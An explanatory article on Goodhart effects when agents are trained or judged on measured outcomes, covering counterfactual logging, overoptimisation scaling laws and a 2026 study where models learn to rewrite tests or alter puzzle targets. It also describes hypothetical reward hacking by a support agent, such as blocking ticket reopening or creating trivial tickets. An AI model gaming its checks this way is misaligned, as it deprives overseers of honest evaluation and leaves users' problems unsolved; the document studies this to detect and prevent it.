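# Goodhart effects when agents are judged by outcomes, and how counterfactual logging helps detect them

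## What are outcome-coupled evaluation and counterfactual logging?

Outcome-coupled evaluation means judging an agent by a measured result of its actions and using that judgement to train, select, pay or rank the agent. The agent can be a person, a team or software. The phrase is a description rather than a standard term. Economists discuss much the same arrangement as incentive pay, and machine-learning researchers discuss it as training on a reward. The agent may raise the measured result without bringing about what the evaluator wanted, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Counterfactual logging is a way to gather evidence of whether this has happened. It means recording, at the time of a decision, what an analyst will later need to estimate the results of the alternatives the agent did not take.

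Both parts of the first definition are necessary. Scoring a weather forecaster on tomorrow's rain does not qualify, because the forecast has no effect on the rain. A dashboard of sales figures that nobody acts on does not qualify either, because the figures don't affect the sales staff's pay or promotion. In *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, Deng and Hu (2015) recommend an arrangement that does qualify. A product team commits to improving a chosen metric by some percentage, and part of its performance review depends on how far the features it shipped moved that metric. Deng and Hu insist on measuring the effect across all users, because a team can much more easily show a large movement among the few who encountered its feature.

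Software can work under similar terms. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) uses as its main example the advertising engine behind the search site Bing, which ranks ads by the advertiser's bid multiplied by an estimated probability of a click. Statistical models produce the estimates, and the resulting placements change the data on which engineers will train the next models. Immediate revenue is easy to count, but the site's owner also needs users to stay satisfied. Too many irrelevant ads lead people to ignore ads altogether or switch to a competitor.

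The general warning is much older than these systems. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The most quoted wording comes from anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on auditing British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law, versions of which go back to 1969, holds that the more a society relies on a social statistic for its decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt that statistic. None of the three statements quantifies the effect, and Strathern's "ceases" suggests that a measure fails all at once, though the damage may well be gradual.

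### The goal, the measure and a second reading

Suppose a company uses a language model with access to customers' accounts as a customer-support agent. The company wants the agent to solve customers' problems, but rewards it for each ticket that it closes and that the customer does not reopen within seven days. This example involves three quantities.

The intended goal, G, is what the evaluator wants, here a solved problem. Observing it takes effort or time, because somebody has to ask the customer or check the account some weeks later. The measured outcome, M, is the recorded quantity that stands in for G, which many writers call the proxy. Here M is 1 if the ticket closes and stays closed for seven days, and 0 otherwise, and the ticketing software can compute it automatically for every case. An independent measure is a second measurement of G that isn't used to optimise the agent. For example,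 the company might have staff phone a random sample of customers after a month, and keep the answers out of the agent's training.

That last condition makes the phone calls independent. If the company began to reward the agent for good answers on the phone, the calls would become another measured outcome with the same weakness as the first. Even independent calls can still be inaccurate, because customers forget and some will say yes to end the conversation.

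M and G can disagree on any single ticket. M counts a ticket as a success if the customer gives up, opens a new ticket instead of reopening the old one, or finds on the ninth day that the fix did not hold. It counts a ticket as a failure if the customer reopens it to say thank you. If such errors stay at a steady rate, a manager can still use M to tell a good month from a bad one. Goodhart drift, by contrast, is a growing gap between the measured outcome and the intended goal, caused by optimising the measured outcome. Suppose that in the agent's first month 75% of tickets count as successes under M, while the phone calls show that 70% of problems were solved. After six months of training on M, the figures are 90% and 71%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 19 because M rose by 15 points while the share of problems solved rose by only 1.

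How far drift goes depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how far training has moved the agent's policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to raise M, or how strongly somebody has selected among candidates for high M. Keeping the best of a hundred versions of the support agent, as ranked by M, applies more pressure than keeping the better of two. Reward hacking is narrower than drift and means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the task. For example, the support agent might give tickets a status that prevents customers from reopening them. Drift can also be less blatant, and the agent could gradually come to favour brisk, confident replies that discourage people from writing back.

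The word "caused" makes the definition of drift hard to apply. The gap in the example might have widened for reasons unrelated to training, such as the company moving the "reopen" button to a page that users rarely visit. To attribute the widening to optimisation, the company has to compare the gap it sees with the gap it would have seen without the optimisation, which nobody has observed.

### Potential outcomes

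Statisticians describe this difficulty using two potential outcomes for each case: Y(1), the result if the agent acts, and Y(0), the result if it does not. The agent's effect on that case is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Once the agent has answered a ticket, the database contains only Y(1), and the missing Y(0) is the counterfactual.

When the agent closes a ticket and it stays closed, Y(1) = 1. If Y(0) = 0, the agent caused that outcome. If Y(0) = 1, the customer would have found the answer on the help page anyway, and the agent added nothing. The company's records look the same in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from that ticket alone whether the agent helped.

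An average is easier to get. As *Mediation Analysis in Online Experiments at Booking.com* (2018) puts the point, an experimenter can never calculate one person's outcome under both conditions but can still estimate the average effect without bias. The step that allows this is short. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over all cases. The two terms on the right need not come from the same tickets. If a coin toss decides which tickets the agent handles, the handled and the unhandled tickets are both random samples of one population, so each group can supply one term. Say the agent handles 1,000 tickets and 800 of them close and stay closed, while 620 of another 1,000 do so without it. The estimated effect is 18 percentage points. The 62% is the counterfactual baseline, the outcome that would have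 occurred without the agent or with a specified alternative action.

Y(0) has no definite value until we specify what happens to a ticket that the agent leaves alone. The ticket could go to a human colleague, get an automatic reply, or sit unanswered, and each choice gives a different baseline and so a different effect. Y can also stand for either of the quantities above, giving the pair M(1) and M(0) or the pair G(1) and G(0). An agent may have a large effect on M and none on G.

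The coin toss prevents misleading comparisons. Bottou and colleagues show what goes wrong without it, using 1986 figures on two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients in each group. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% to 87%) and among patients with large stones (73% to 69%). The less invasive procedure looked better overall because doctors had given it mostly to patients with small stones, who tend to recover whatever the treatment. A support desk that routes password resets to the software agent and billing disputes to people would make the agent look misleadingly good in the same way. An analyst who knows about the routing can correct for it by comparing similar cases, but Bottou and colleagues say the trouble comes from confounding variables that nobody knows about, and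 random assignment deals with those as well.

### Where counterfactual logging comes from

The phrase "counterfactual logging" comes from online experiments, or A/B tests, in which a website randomly assigns users to a control group that sees the existing version or a treatment group that sees a changed one. Suppose the change is a better answer to questions about the weather. Few searches concern the weather, and Deng and Hu mention features that come up in less than 0.1% of traffic. The site can log which searches in the treatment group brought up the new answer, but for the control group, where nobody saw it, the site has to work out and record which searches would have done so. Deng and Hu call this "proper counterfactual logging" in passing, without defining it formally, which suggests that practitioners already knew the phrase in 2015. The logging let analysts compare only the affected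 searches in both groups and leave out the rest, which are mostly noise.

*Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021), which draws on work at Airbnb, describes the mechanism more generally: the experiment system can compare the treatment and control experiences at any time, so it can label whether they really differ for a given user. The textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) has index entries for counterfactual logging, Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the "gameability" of metrics. The direct way to build a counterfactual log is to run both versions on every request and show the user only one. *A/B Testing Triggers*, a blog post by Kuan-Hao (Wilson), a Google employee, reports that some teams there call this "Shadow Mode".

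Exposure logging records only events that took place, while counterfactual logging also records events that did not. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes exposure logging in PlanOut, a Facebook system that automatically logs each time a user reaches the part of the site where the experiment takes effect.

The Microsoft and Airbnb papers describe using these records to improve statistical precision. The records could also help show whether an agent has been raising its score at the expense of the goal, but this is an inference from how the methods work.

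### Four ways to record an alternative

For that purpose the original sense, a record of what the other version would have shown, is too narrow. The wider sense used here takes in any record, made when a decision is made, that helps to estimate the result of an alternative. It has four forms:

- A holdout is a randomly chosen group of cases that the agent does not handle.
- A shadow log records what a second system would have done in the same case, although its choice never took effect.
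- Logged propensities are the probabilities with which the acting policy chose the actions it took.
- Fork-and-replay restores a recorded run at one step, changes one thing and lets the agent continue.

A holdout is a control group, so calling it a log is a slight stretch. It belongs in the list because recording the random assignment lets the results of the unhandled tickets serve as a baseline.

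A shadow log is closest to the original practice, but it records only the alternative action, not its result. For example, a second support agent may draft a reply to every ticket, but customers never see the drafts, so there are no reactions to log. Spotify's *What is Counterfactual Logging?*, a glossary entry from the company's experimentation product, acknowledges this limit in its own method and presents the log as a way to screen ideas before a proper experiment. Deng and colleagues encounter a related limit when a feature requires the user to opt in. The site can compute what it would have offered a member of the control group, but not whether that person would have accepted.

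Propensities help answer a different question, posed by Bottou and colleagues: how would the system have performed during data collection if some part of it had been different? They wanted to answer it without a new experiment, since each experiment on the Bing ad engine required fully implementing the change and typically took a couple of months. Estimating how one policy would perform from data logged under another is called off-policy evaluation. Suppose the support agent responds to a damaged parcel by offering a refund with probability 0.2 and sending a help article with probability 0.8. If the log records those probabilities, an analyst can reweight the recorded results to estimate how an agent that gave refunds half the time would have done. This doesn't work if the agent never gives refunds, because the log then has no refund results to reweight. The logging policy must sometimes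 take every action that the evaluated policy would take, a condition called overlap.

A recent system at Pinterest ensures overlap by randomizing some of its decisions. According to *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026), the company sets aside a small, fixed share of its traffic in which each request triggers the shopping system with probability 0.5. Pinterest logs each decision with the features of the request, so analysts know the propensities exactly instead of having to estimate them. Pinterest calls this share of traffic the "Shopping Holdout", though only the half that does not trigger the system is a holdout in the sense above.

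According to the same paper, exact counterfactual data for a single session is impossible to build. Fork-and-replay comes closer than the other forms because a software agent, unlike a shopper, can return to an earlier state. An engineer could restore the support agent to the step just before it closed a ticket, remove the line about the seven-day rule from its instructions, and see whether it still closes the ticket. Since many agents act partly at random, the second run might differ from the first even if the instructions stayed the same. A placebo run, which is a replay with nothing changed, measures how much difference restarting makes on its own. The customer can't be restored in the same way, so any customer replies after the fork must be simulated or left out.

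All of this depends on what the log contains. Spotify asks for enough context to reconstruct the decision: the state of the user, the options available, the information the model had, and the action taken. For the support agent, that means the ticket as it stood when the agent read it, the account data it could see, the model version, the reply it sent, and the probability of that reply. Most of these are easy to save at the time but hard to recover later. A month later, the customer has a different balance and the company has replaced the model, so the probability the old model assigned to its reply can't be recovered.

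## Why does optimising a measured outcome lead away from the goal?

A manager at the support company might go through last year's tickets and find that M was a sound measure of G for them, because most of the tickets that stayed closed for seven days were solved problems. But once the company trains the agent on M, the agent starts to send replies that are rare or absent in last year's records, and the manager has no evidence about whether M tracks G for those replies.

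*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between M and G can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Selection alone, such as keeping the best-scoring of several agents, can produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects arise when whoever is in charge intervenes in the system, and adversarial effects require another party with its own aims. The four often occur together, so a widening gap between M and G may have more than one cause.

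### The four kinds in the support agent

Regressional effects come from noise. When the company picks the version of the agent with the highest M, it selects partly for solved problems and partly for whatever else pushed M up, such as an easy batch of tickets. The winner's score therefore overstates its quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because any inexact measure contains some error to select for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest kind to correct for, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score.

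Extremal effects occur when a measure works in the usual range but fails outside it. Suppose about a quarter of customers wrote back within seven days last year, and silence from the rest usually meant that the fix had worked. An agent that gets silence from 99% of customers is far outside that range, and many of its silent customers may have given up. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two sources of this failure. An analyst may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line that matches the observed range but misses a curve further out. Or the relationship itself may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Such a sharp change is hard to anticipate from ordinary data.

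Causal Goodhart effects come from acting on a correlation. In the company's records, solving a problem leaves the customer feeling reassured, and a reassured customer doesn't reopen the ticket. If the company therefore tells the agent to end every message by saying the issue is fully resolved, customers feel reassured whether or not anyone has fixed the problem, so M goes up and carries less information about G. Manheim and Garrabrant call this intervening on an intermediary. In a cruder version, someone sets the metric directly, like a teacher who changes the grades.

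The standard example of an adversarial effect is the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. Our support agent earns a reward for each ticket it closes, so it could similarly open trivial tickets and close them. Manheim and Garrabrant model this "cobra effect" by adding the regulator's metric to the agent's old goal. Training on M adds the metric in the same way, so the effect doesn't require a malicious agent. Adversarial effects can also occur without any incentive scheme. A vendor that knows the company will buy whichever agent scores best in a trial can tune its product to the trial. Agents that degrade the evaluator itself raise separate problems.

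### Choosing the best of a thousand

The regressional effect is simple to calculate. Let G be the true quality of a version of the support agent and E be everything else that moves its score M, so that M = G + E. Assume G and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The company tests 1,000 versions and keeps the one with the highest M.

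M is the sum of two independent quantities with variance 1, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, which puts the winner's M at 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58 on average. For the part of this that is true quality, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula. With both means at zero it reduces to

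average G given M = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

where m is the observed score. The two variances are equal here, so half of the score is quality and half is error, and the winner's G averages about 2.29. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives:

| Candidates tested | Winner's average M | Winner's average G | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
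| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The gap grows with selection, so this counts as Goodhart drift. But G also rises in every row, so the company gets a better agent each time it tests more candidates, though not as good as the score suggests. With a noisier measure, G makes up a smaller share of the winner's score. If E had a standard deviation of 2, the winner's M would average 7.25 and its G only 1.45.

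If E is luck with the month's tickets, a second test on fresh tickets would expose the gap, because the winner's M would fall to about 2.29. If E is a lasting trait, such as a brisk manner that discourages replies, the winner would get the same inflated 4.58 on fresh tickets, and only an independent measure of G would reveal the gap.

Gao and colleagues also conclude that if the error is independent of quality and either normal or confined to a narrow range, true quality can never fall as the score rises. This kind of noise alone therefore could not explain the fall they observed.

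### Why the goal can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation of such falls. The paper studies Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite set of states, picks an action in each, and collects a reward for it.

A policy in this model can be written as a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action, giving how often the policy takes that action in that state (with later steps counting for less). If each list gives the coordinates of a point, the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. The corners are policies that never randomise. A reward function is also a list with one number per pair, and a policy's expected reward is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results.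 The reward function therefore defines a direction in the same space, and policies further in that direction score higher. The highest score is always reached at a corner, or along a whole edge or face if several policies tie.

The proxy reward and the true reward are two such directions. Karwowski and colleagues measure their disagreement by the angle between them, after removing any component that doesn't affect how policies compare. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

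A two-dimensional example shows what happens in between. Suppose half of the support agent's tickets are about passwords and half are about bills. On a password ticket, the agent either walks the customer through a reset or sends a generic article. On a billing ticket, it either sends a quick reassurance or investigates the charge. Let x be the share of password tickets that get the walk-through and y the share of billing tickets that get the reassurance. Every policy is a point in a square, with x and y each between 0 and 1. Suppose also that M = x + 0.5y, because both habits keep tickets closed, and G = x − 0.5y, because reassurance leaves wrong bills uncorrected. The directions in which M and G increase fastest are then about 53 degrees apart.

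Training starts at the centre of the square, with an agent that picks at random. M rises fastest when x increases twice as fast as y, and this path meets the edge of the square at x = 1, y = 0.75. Along it, M rises from 0.75 to 1.375 and G from 0.25 to 0.625, because the gains on passwords outweigh the losses on bills. At the edge no password gains are left, so the only way to raise M further is to send more reassurance. Training therefore moves along the edge to the corner at x = 1, y = 1, which raises M to 1.5 but lowers G to 0.5.

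The best corner for G is x = 1, y = 0, where the agent investigates every bill. Training on M ends there if reassurance lowers M even slightly, but at the other end of the edge if reassurance raises M even slightly. In this square, the switch happens when the angle between M and G passes about 27 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues found a critical angle of this kind in a small process with two states and two actions. In larger polytopes, the path bends each time it meets a new face, and the true reward may start falling at any of these bends. Each bend also turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so more optimisation makes a fall more likely.

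To estimate how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments: grids, grids with a cliff, randomly connected states (up to 512 of them) and branching trees. For each environment they drew two reward functions at random and took one as the true reward. They mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies, each further from the true reward than the last. They then optimised each proxy at increasing pressure and recorded the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

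The 19.3% figure depends on the sampling. The furthest proxies were nearly unrelated to the true reward, and a competent designer would start with a closer one. But a real support agent can do far more things than an agent moving around a grid. The figure also counts only cases where the true reward dropped, and excludes those where it kept rising but fell further behind the proxy.

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy. Training should stop at the first step for which

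(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy direction)

where distance means distance in the polytope. Early in training, each step runs nearly parallel to the proxy and earns a lot of proxy reward per unit of distance. Later steps run at a growing angle to it and earn less. Once the angle between the step and the proxy, added to θ, exceeds 90 degrees, at least one reward that could be the true one points away from the step, and continuing would lower it. In the square, with θ at 53 degrees, the first leg runs exactly along the proxy, so training continues. The leg along the edge is 63 degrees off, which takes the sum to 116, so the rule stops training at x = 1, y = 0.75, exactly where G peaks on this path.

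The rule prevented every fall in the true reward in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops training as soon as any candidate for the true reward would fall, even if most would still rise. It also needs an upper bound on θ. If the designer's bound is too low, the result can be as bad as training without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from a costly but accurate evaluation, such as expert judgement. The support company's phone calls could serve as this evaluation.

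### How the curve looks in language models

Language models have far too many states for anyone to draw the polytope, so researchers measure the curve directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model. Checking the result against people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Here G is the gold score and M is the proxy score.

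They optimised against the proxy with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, as in the table above. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both methods, they measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the original. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its original probability, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000.

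With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores closely followed two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and are fitted separately for each method. α sets the initial climb, and β sets how soon the curve turns down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form after seeing data up to 1,000 samples and then tested it up to 60,000, so its fit beyond 1,000 samples was a prediction.

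The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β) with height α²/(4β). With the round numbers α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at d = 5, or 25 nats, with a gain of 2.5. At d = 10 the gain is back to zero, and the optimised policy is no better than the original. This peak is beyond practical reach, because best-of-n needs about 200 billion samples to get to 25 nats. Doubling β to 0.2 halves the peak gain and moves the peak to 6.25 nats, which takes only about 1,400 samples.

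For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height there is β times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at d = 2.72 with a gain of 1.36, and the gain returns to zero at d = 7.39. The gain returns to zero at e (about 2.72) times the peak distance for reinforcement learning, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

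Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence alone is not enough to tell which of two methods has over-optimised more. More comparison data and larger proxy models both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but, to the surprise of Gao and colleagues, did not over-optimise more. The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence during training, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

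Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which train the language model directly on preference pairs. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, used GPT-4 as the judge, and saw quality rise and then fall as the KL budget grew. Some runs with large KL budgets peaked after a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data do not favour the logarithmic form. The largest model showed little or no over-optimisation when trained with a method called IPO.

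None of this work says how large a KL budget a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address that question. They prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pC)})

where K is the KL budget, C is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The argument resembles the best-of-1,000 example. C comparisons involve at most 2C different answers, so the data can at most identify the best of those, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

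The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling that number justifies only about 0.7 more nats. Aouad and colleagues varied it from 600 to 300,000, a range over which the square root of the logarithm rises by only 40%.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in C explained 57.1%. But a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the predicted curve when the preference labels were noisy. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The larger proxies separated the two curves more clearly when the labels had no noise.

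The bound assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. It also flattens out where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, so it limits what optimisation can gain but does not explain the eventual loss. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had written, and they propose testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

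### Rare, enormous errors

A KL limit protects the goal only if a small change in the policy cannot produce a huge change in the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on the tails of the error E in the score M = G + E, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that value grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

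Suppose that under the original policy the probability of a score above t is 1/t², so a score above one million occurs once in a trillion answers. A new policy produces such scores once in 100,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is higher by at least 10 (1,000,000 / 100,000), but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.00015 nats, so hardly any KL penalty would discourage the change. If the distribution were light-tailed, with a probability of e^(−t) for a score above t, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

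Kwa and colleagues prove the general version. If the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. When the heavy tail comes from E and G is light-tailed, such a policy does not meaningfully raise the average G, because a tiny KL divergence cannot move the average of a light-tailed quantity by much. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If instead G and E are independent and both light-tailed, and G has no upper limit, the best policy's average G rises without bound as the designer relaxes the penalty.

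The tails also matter without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider an optimiser that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, the accepted answers end up only average in quality, because almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the effect of over-optimising depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

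It is unclear how much this threatens current training. The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may never find them. The problem also can't arise if the score has an upper limit. The support agent's M is 0 or 1 on each ticket, so no single ticket can earn a million points. If a company instead rewarded the agent by the money each ticket saved, with no upper limit, one mistyped figure could outweigh a year of good work.

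Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for text that Starling would overrate but found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would gain 0.026 points for about 13 nats of KL divergence. However, they doubt that errors in real reward models are independent of quality, an assumption that their reassuring result for light-tailed errors requires.

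### Effort moves to what the measure covers

Economists reached a related conclusion without relying on noise or geometry. Prendergast (1999) gives the example of a baseball player with a bonus for home runs, who will try to hit one even when a different play would be better. Home runs are easy to measure with almost no error, but the bonus distorts the player's choices because it rewards only one of the several parts of the job.

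*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave this idea its standard form. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and how burdensome the work is depends on the total effort. When one task pays more, time spent on the others means giving up more pay, so the worker shifts effort towards the paid task. If the employer can't measure the other tasks, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when a good measure of one task exists and workers respond strongly to it. A fixed wage works in the model only because the worker will put some effort into every task without a bonus. The paper's best-known example is the debate over paying teachers by test scores, where a bonus could draw teaching away from whatever the tests leave out.

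Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents. They assume that the quality of an agent's work has several dimensions and that the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent responds to the evaluation and has limited effort, such as computation, to divide among the dimensions. More effort on any dimension raises its quality, but with diminishing returns. A number λ between 0 and 1 is the share of the agent's behaviour that follows the evaluation, and the rest follows what the designer wanted. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent puts less than the ideal effort into the unmeasured dimensions, and that the overall result is worse than the best the agent could have achieved.

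Suppose the support agent's work has two dimensions, speed and lasting repair, which the company values equally, but the company measures only speed. Let quality on each dimension be the square root of the effort spent on it, with one unit of effort in total. An even split gives the highest combined quality, 1.41. If λ is 0.5 and the evaluation weights speed exactly as the company does, the agent's effective weights are 1 for speed and 0.5 for repair. The agent then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, 80% to speed and 20% to repair. Speed improves from 0.71 to 0.89, repair falls from 0.71 to 0.45, and combined quality falls 5% to 1.34. With λ at 0.9, the agent spends 99% of its effort on speed and the loss is 23%. With λ at 0.1, the loss is about 0.1%.

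Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as inevitable, but their theorem guarantees only some loss relative to the ideal, and that loss may be too small to matter. The theorem also assumes the agent's total effort is fixed, but training usually makes an agent more capable as well. If training doubled the support agent's effective effort while raising λ from 0 to 0.5, combined quality would rise from 1.41 to 1.90, but repair would still fall from 0.71 to 0.63, so more customers' problems would come back.

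Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact, because the agent can misuse the output of one as the input to another. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of dimensions that the evaluation covers tends to zero. They conclude that the distortion must grow without bound, but the theorem they cite proves only that some distortion exists, and they report no experiment. Their testable prediction is that the same model, given more tools, should do worse on the dimensions that nobody scores.

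The theorem does not hold if the evaluation covers every dimension, which formal verification of a program can sometimes achieve, or if the agent ignores the evaluation. It is weaker when dimensions overlap. For example, an agent that has to diagnose a fault properly to answer quickly will also produce lasting repairs, so rewarding it for speed does the company much less harm.

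## How far do current AI agents drift from what their scores are meant to measure?

Researchers who study AI agents need to measure the goal separately from the score to notice drift. To attribute the gap between the two to optimisation, they also have to see it grow during optimisation or compare it with the gap in a run without that optimisation pressure. Two training studies from 2026 do this. Studies of finished agents usually compare the score with the goal only once, which can show that the score is a poor measure but not that optimisation widened the gap.

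### Training on tests that the agent can exploit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine all the given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For 2, 3 and 7 with a target of 13, one answer is 2 × 3 + 7. One program file has a blank for the answer, another contains the test that checks it, and the model can change both. It can solve the puzzle honestly, but it can also change the target to 12 and submit 2 + 3 + 7, or rewrite the test to accept anything.

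Here M is 1 if the test passes, and G is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues could compute G exactly for every attempt, but they trained the models only on M and a basic reward for formatting. They count an attempt as a hack if M is 1 and G is 0. The hack rate therefore equals the average of M minus the average of G, plus the share of attempts, if any, that solve the puzzle but fail the test.

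Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open-weight models. Six got better at the puzzles and two learned to hack. They then added a common step, fine-tuning the model on solutions from a stronger one. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and they kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks, which o4-mini sometimes wrote when it couldn't find an answer.

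After this fine-tuning, the six models that had resisted hacking still almost never hacked, but several hacked more often during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hack rate of 96%, and Qwen3-8B passed 80% during training. Some models gave up correct methods they had already learned. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never hacked when it was fine-tuned on data containing hacks but given no reinforcement learning. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the data and ran the same reinforcement learning, the hack rate stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Only the combination produced the 96%, so optimisation caused this drift, but optimising a flawed measure was not enough on its own in runs of this length. In a longer run, the model might still have found the flaw by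 chance, as two of the eight models did without seeing any examples.

The number of hacks in the fine-tuning data also mattered. In a further experiment on three small models, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B, whose hack rate had stayed below 20% with the original data, reached about 80% with all three shares, though it took longer with 5%. Qwen2.5-3B's hack rate levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at roughly 50% when 10% or 20% were.

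Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All brought the hack rate below 20%, but their effects on G differed widely. A strict instruction not to modify the tests reduced the share of solved puzzles to zero, while a milder one left it near 40%. Judged by hack rate alone, the strict instruction would look like a success, because a model that passes nothing has a hack rate of zero. "Inoculation prompting", which tells the model to exploit the flaw during training and drops that instruction afterwards, also lowered G at first, and G recovered only partly.

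Penalizing tampering worked better. The trainers compared the files before and after each attempt and deducted between 0.25 and 0.75 from the reward if the model had tampered with them. Even after the largest deduction, a hack received 0.25 and a failed attempt received nothing, so the model still gained by hacking puzzles it couldn't solve. The share of solved puzzles kept rising anyway. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data gave the best result, but someone has to check every example against the true goal once.

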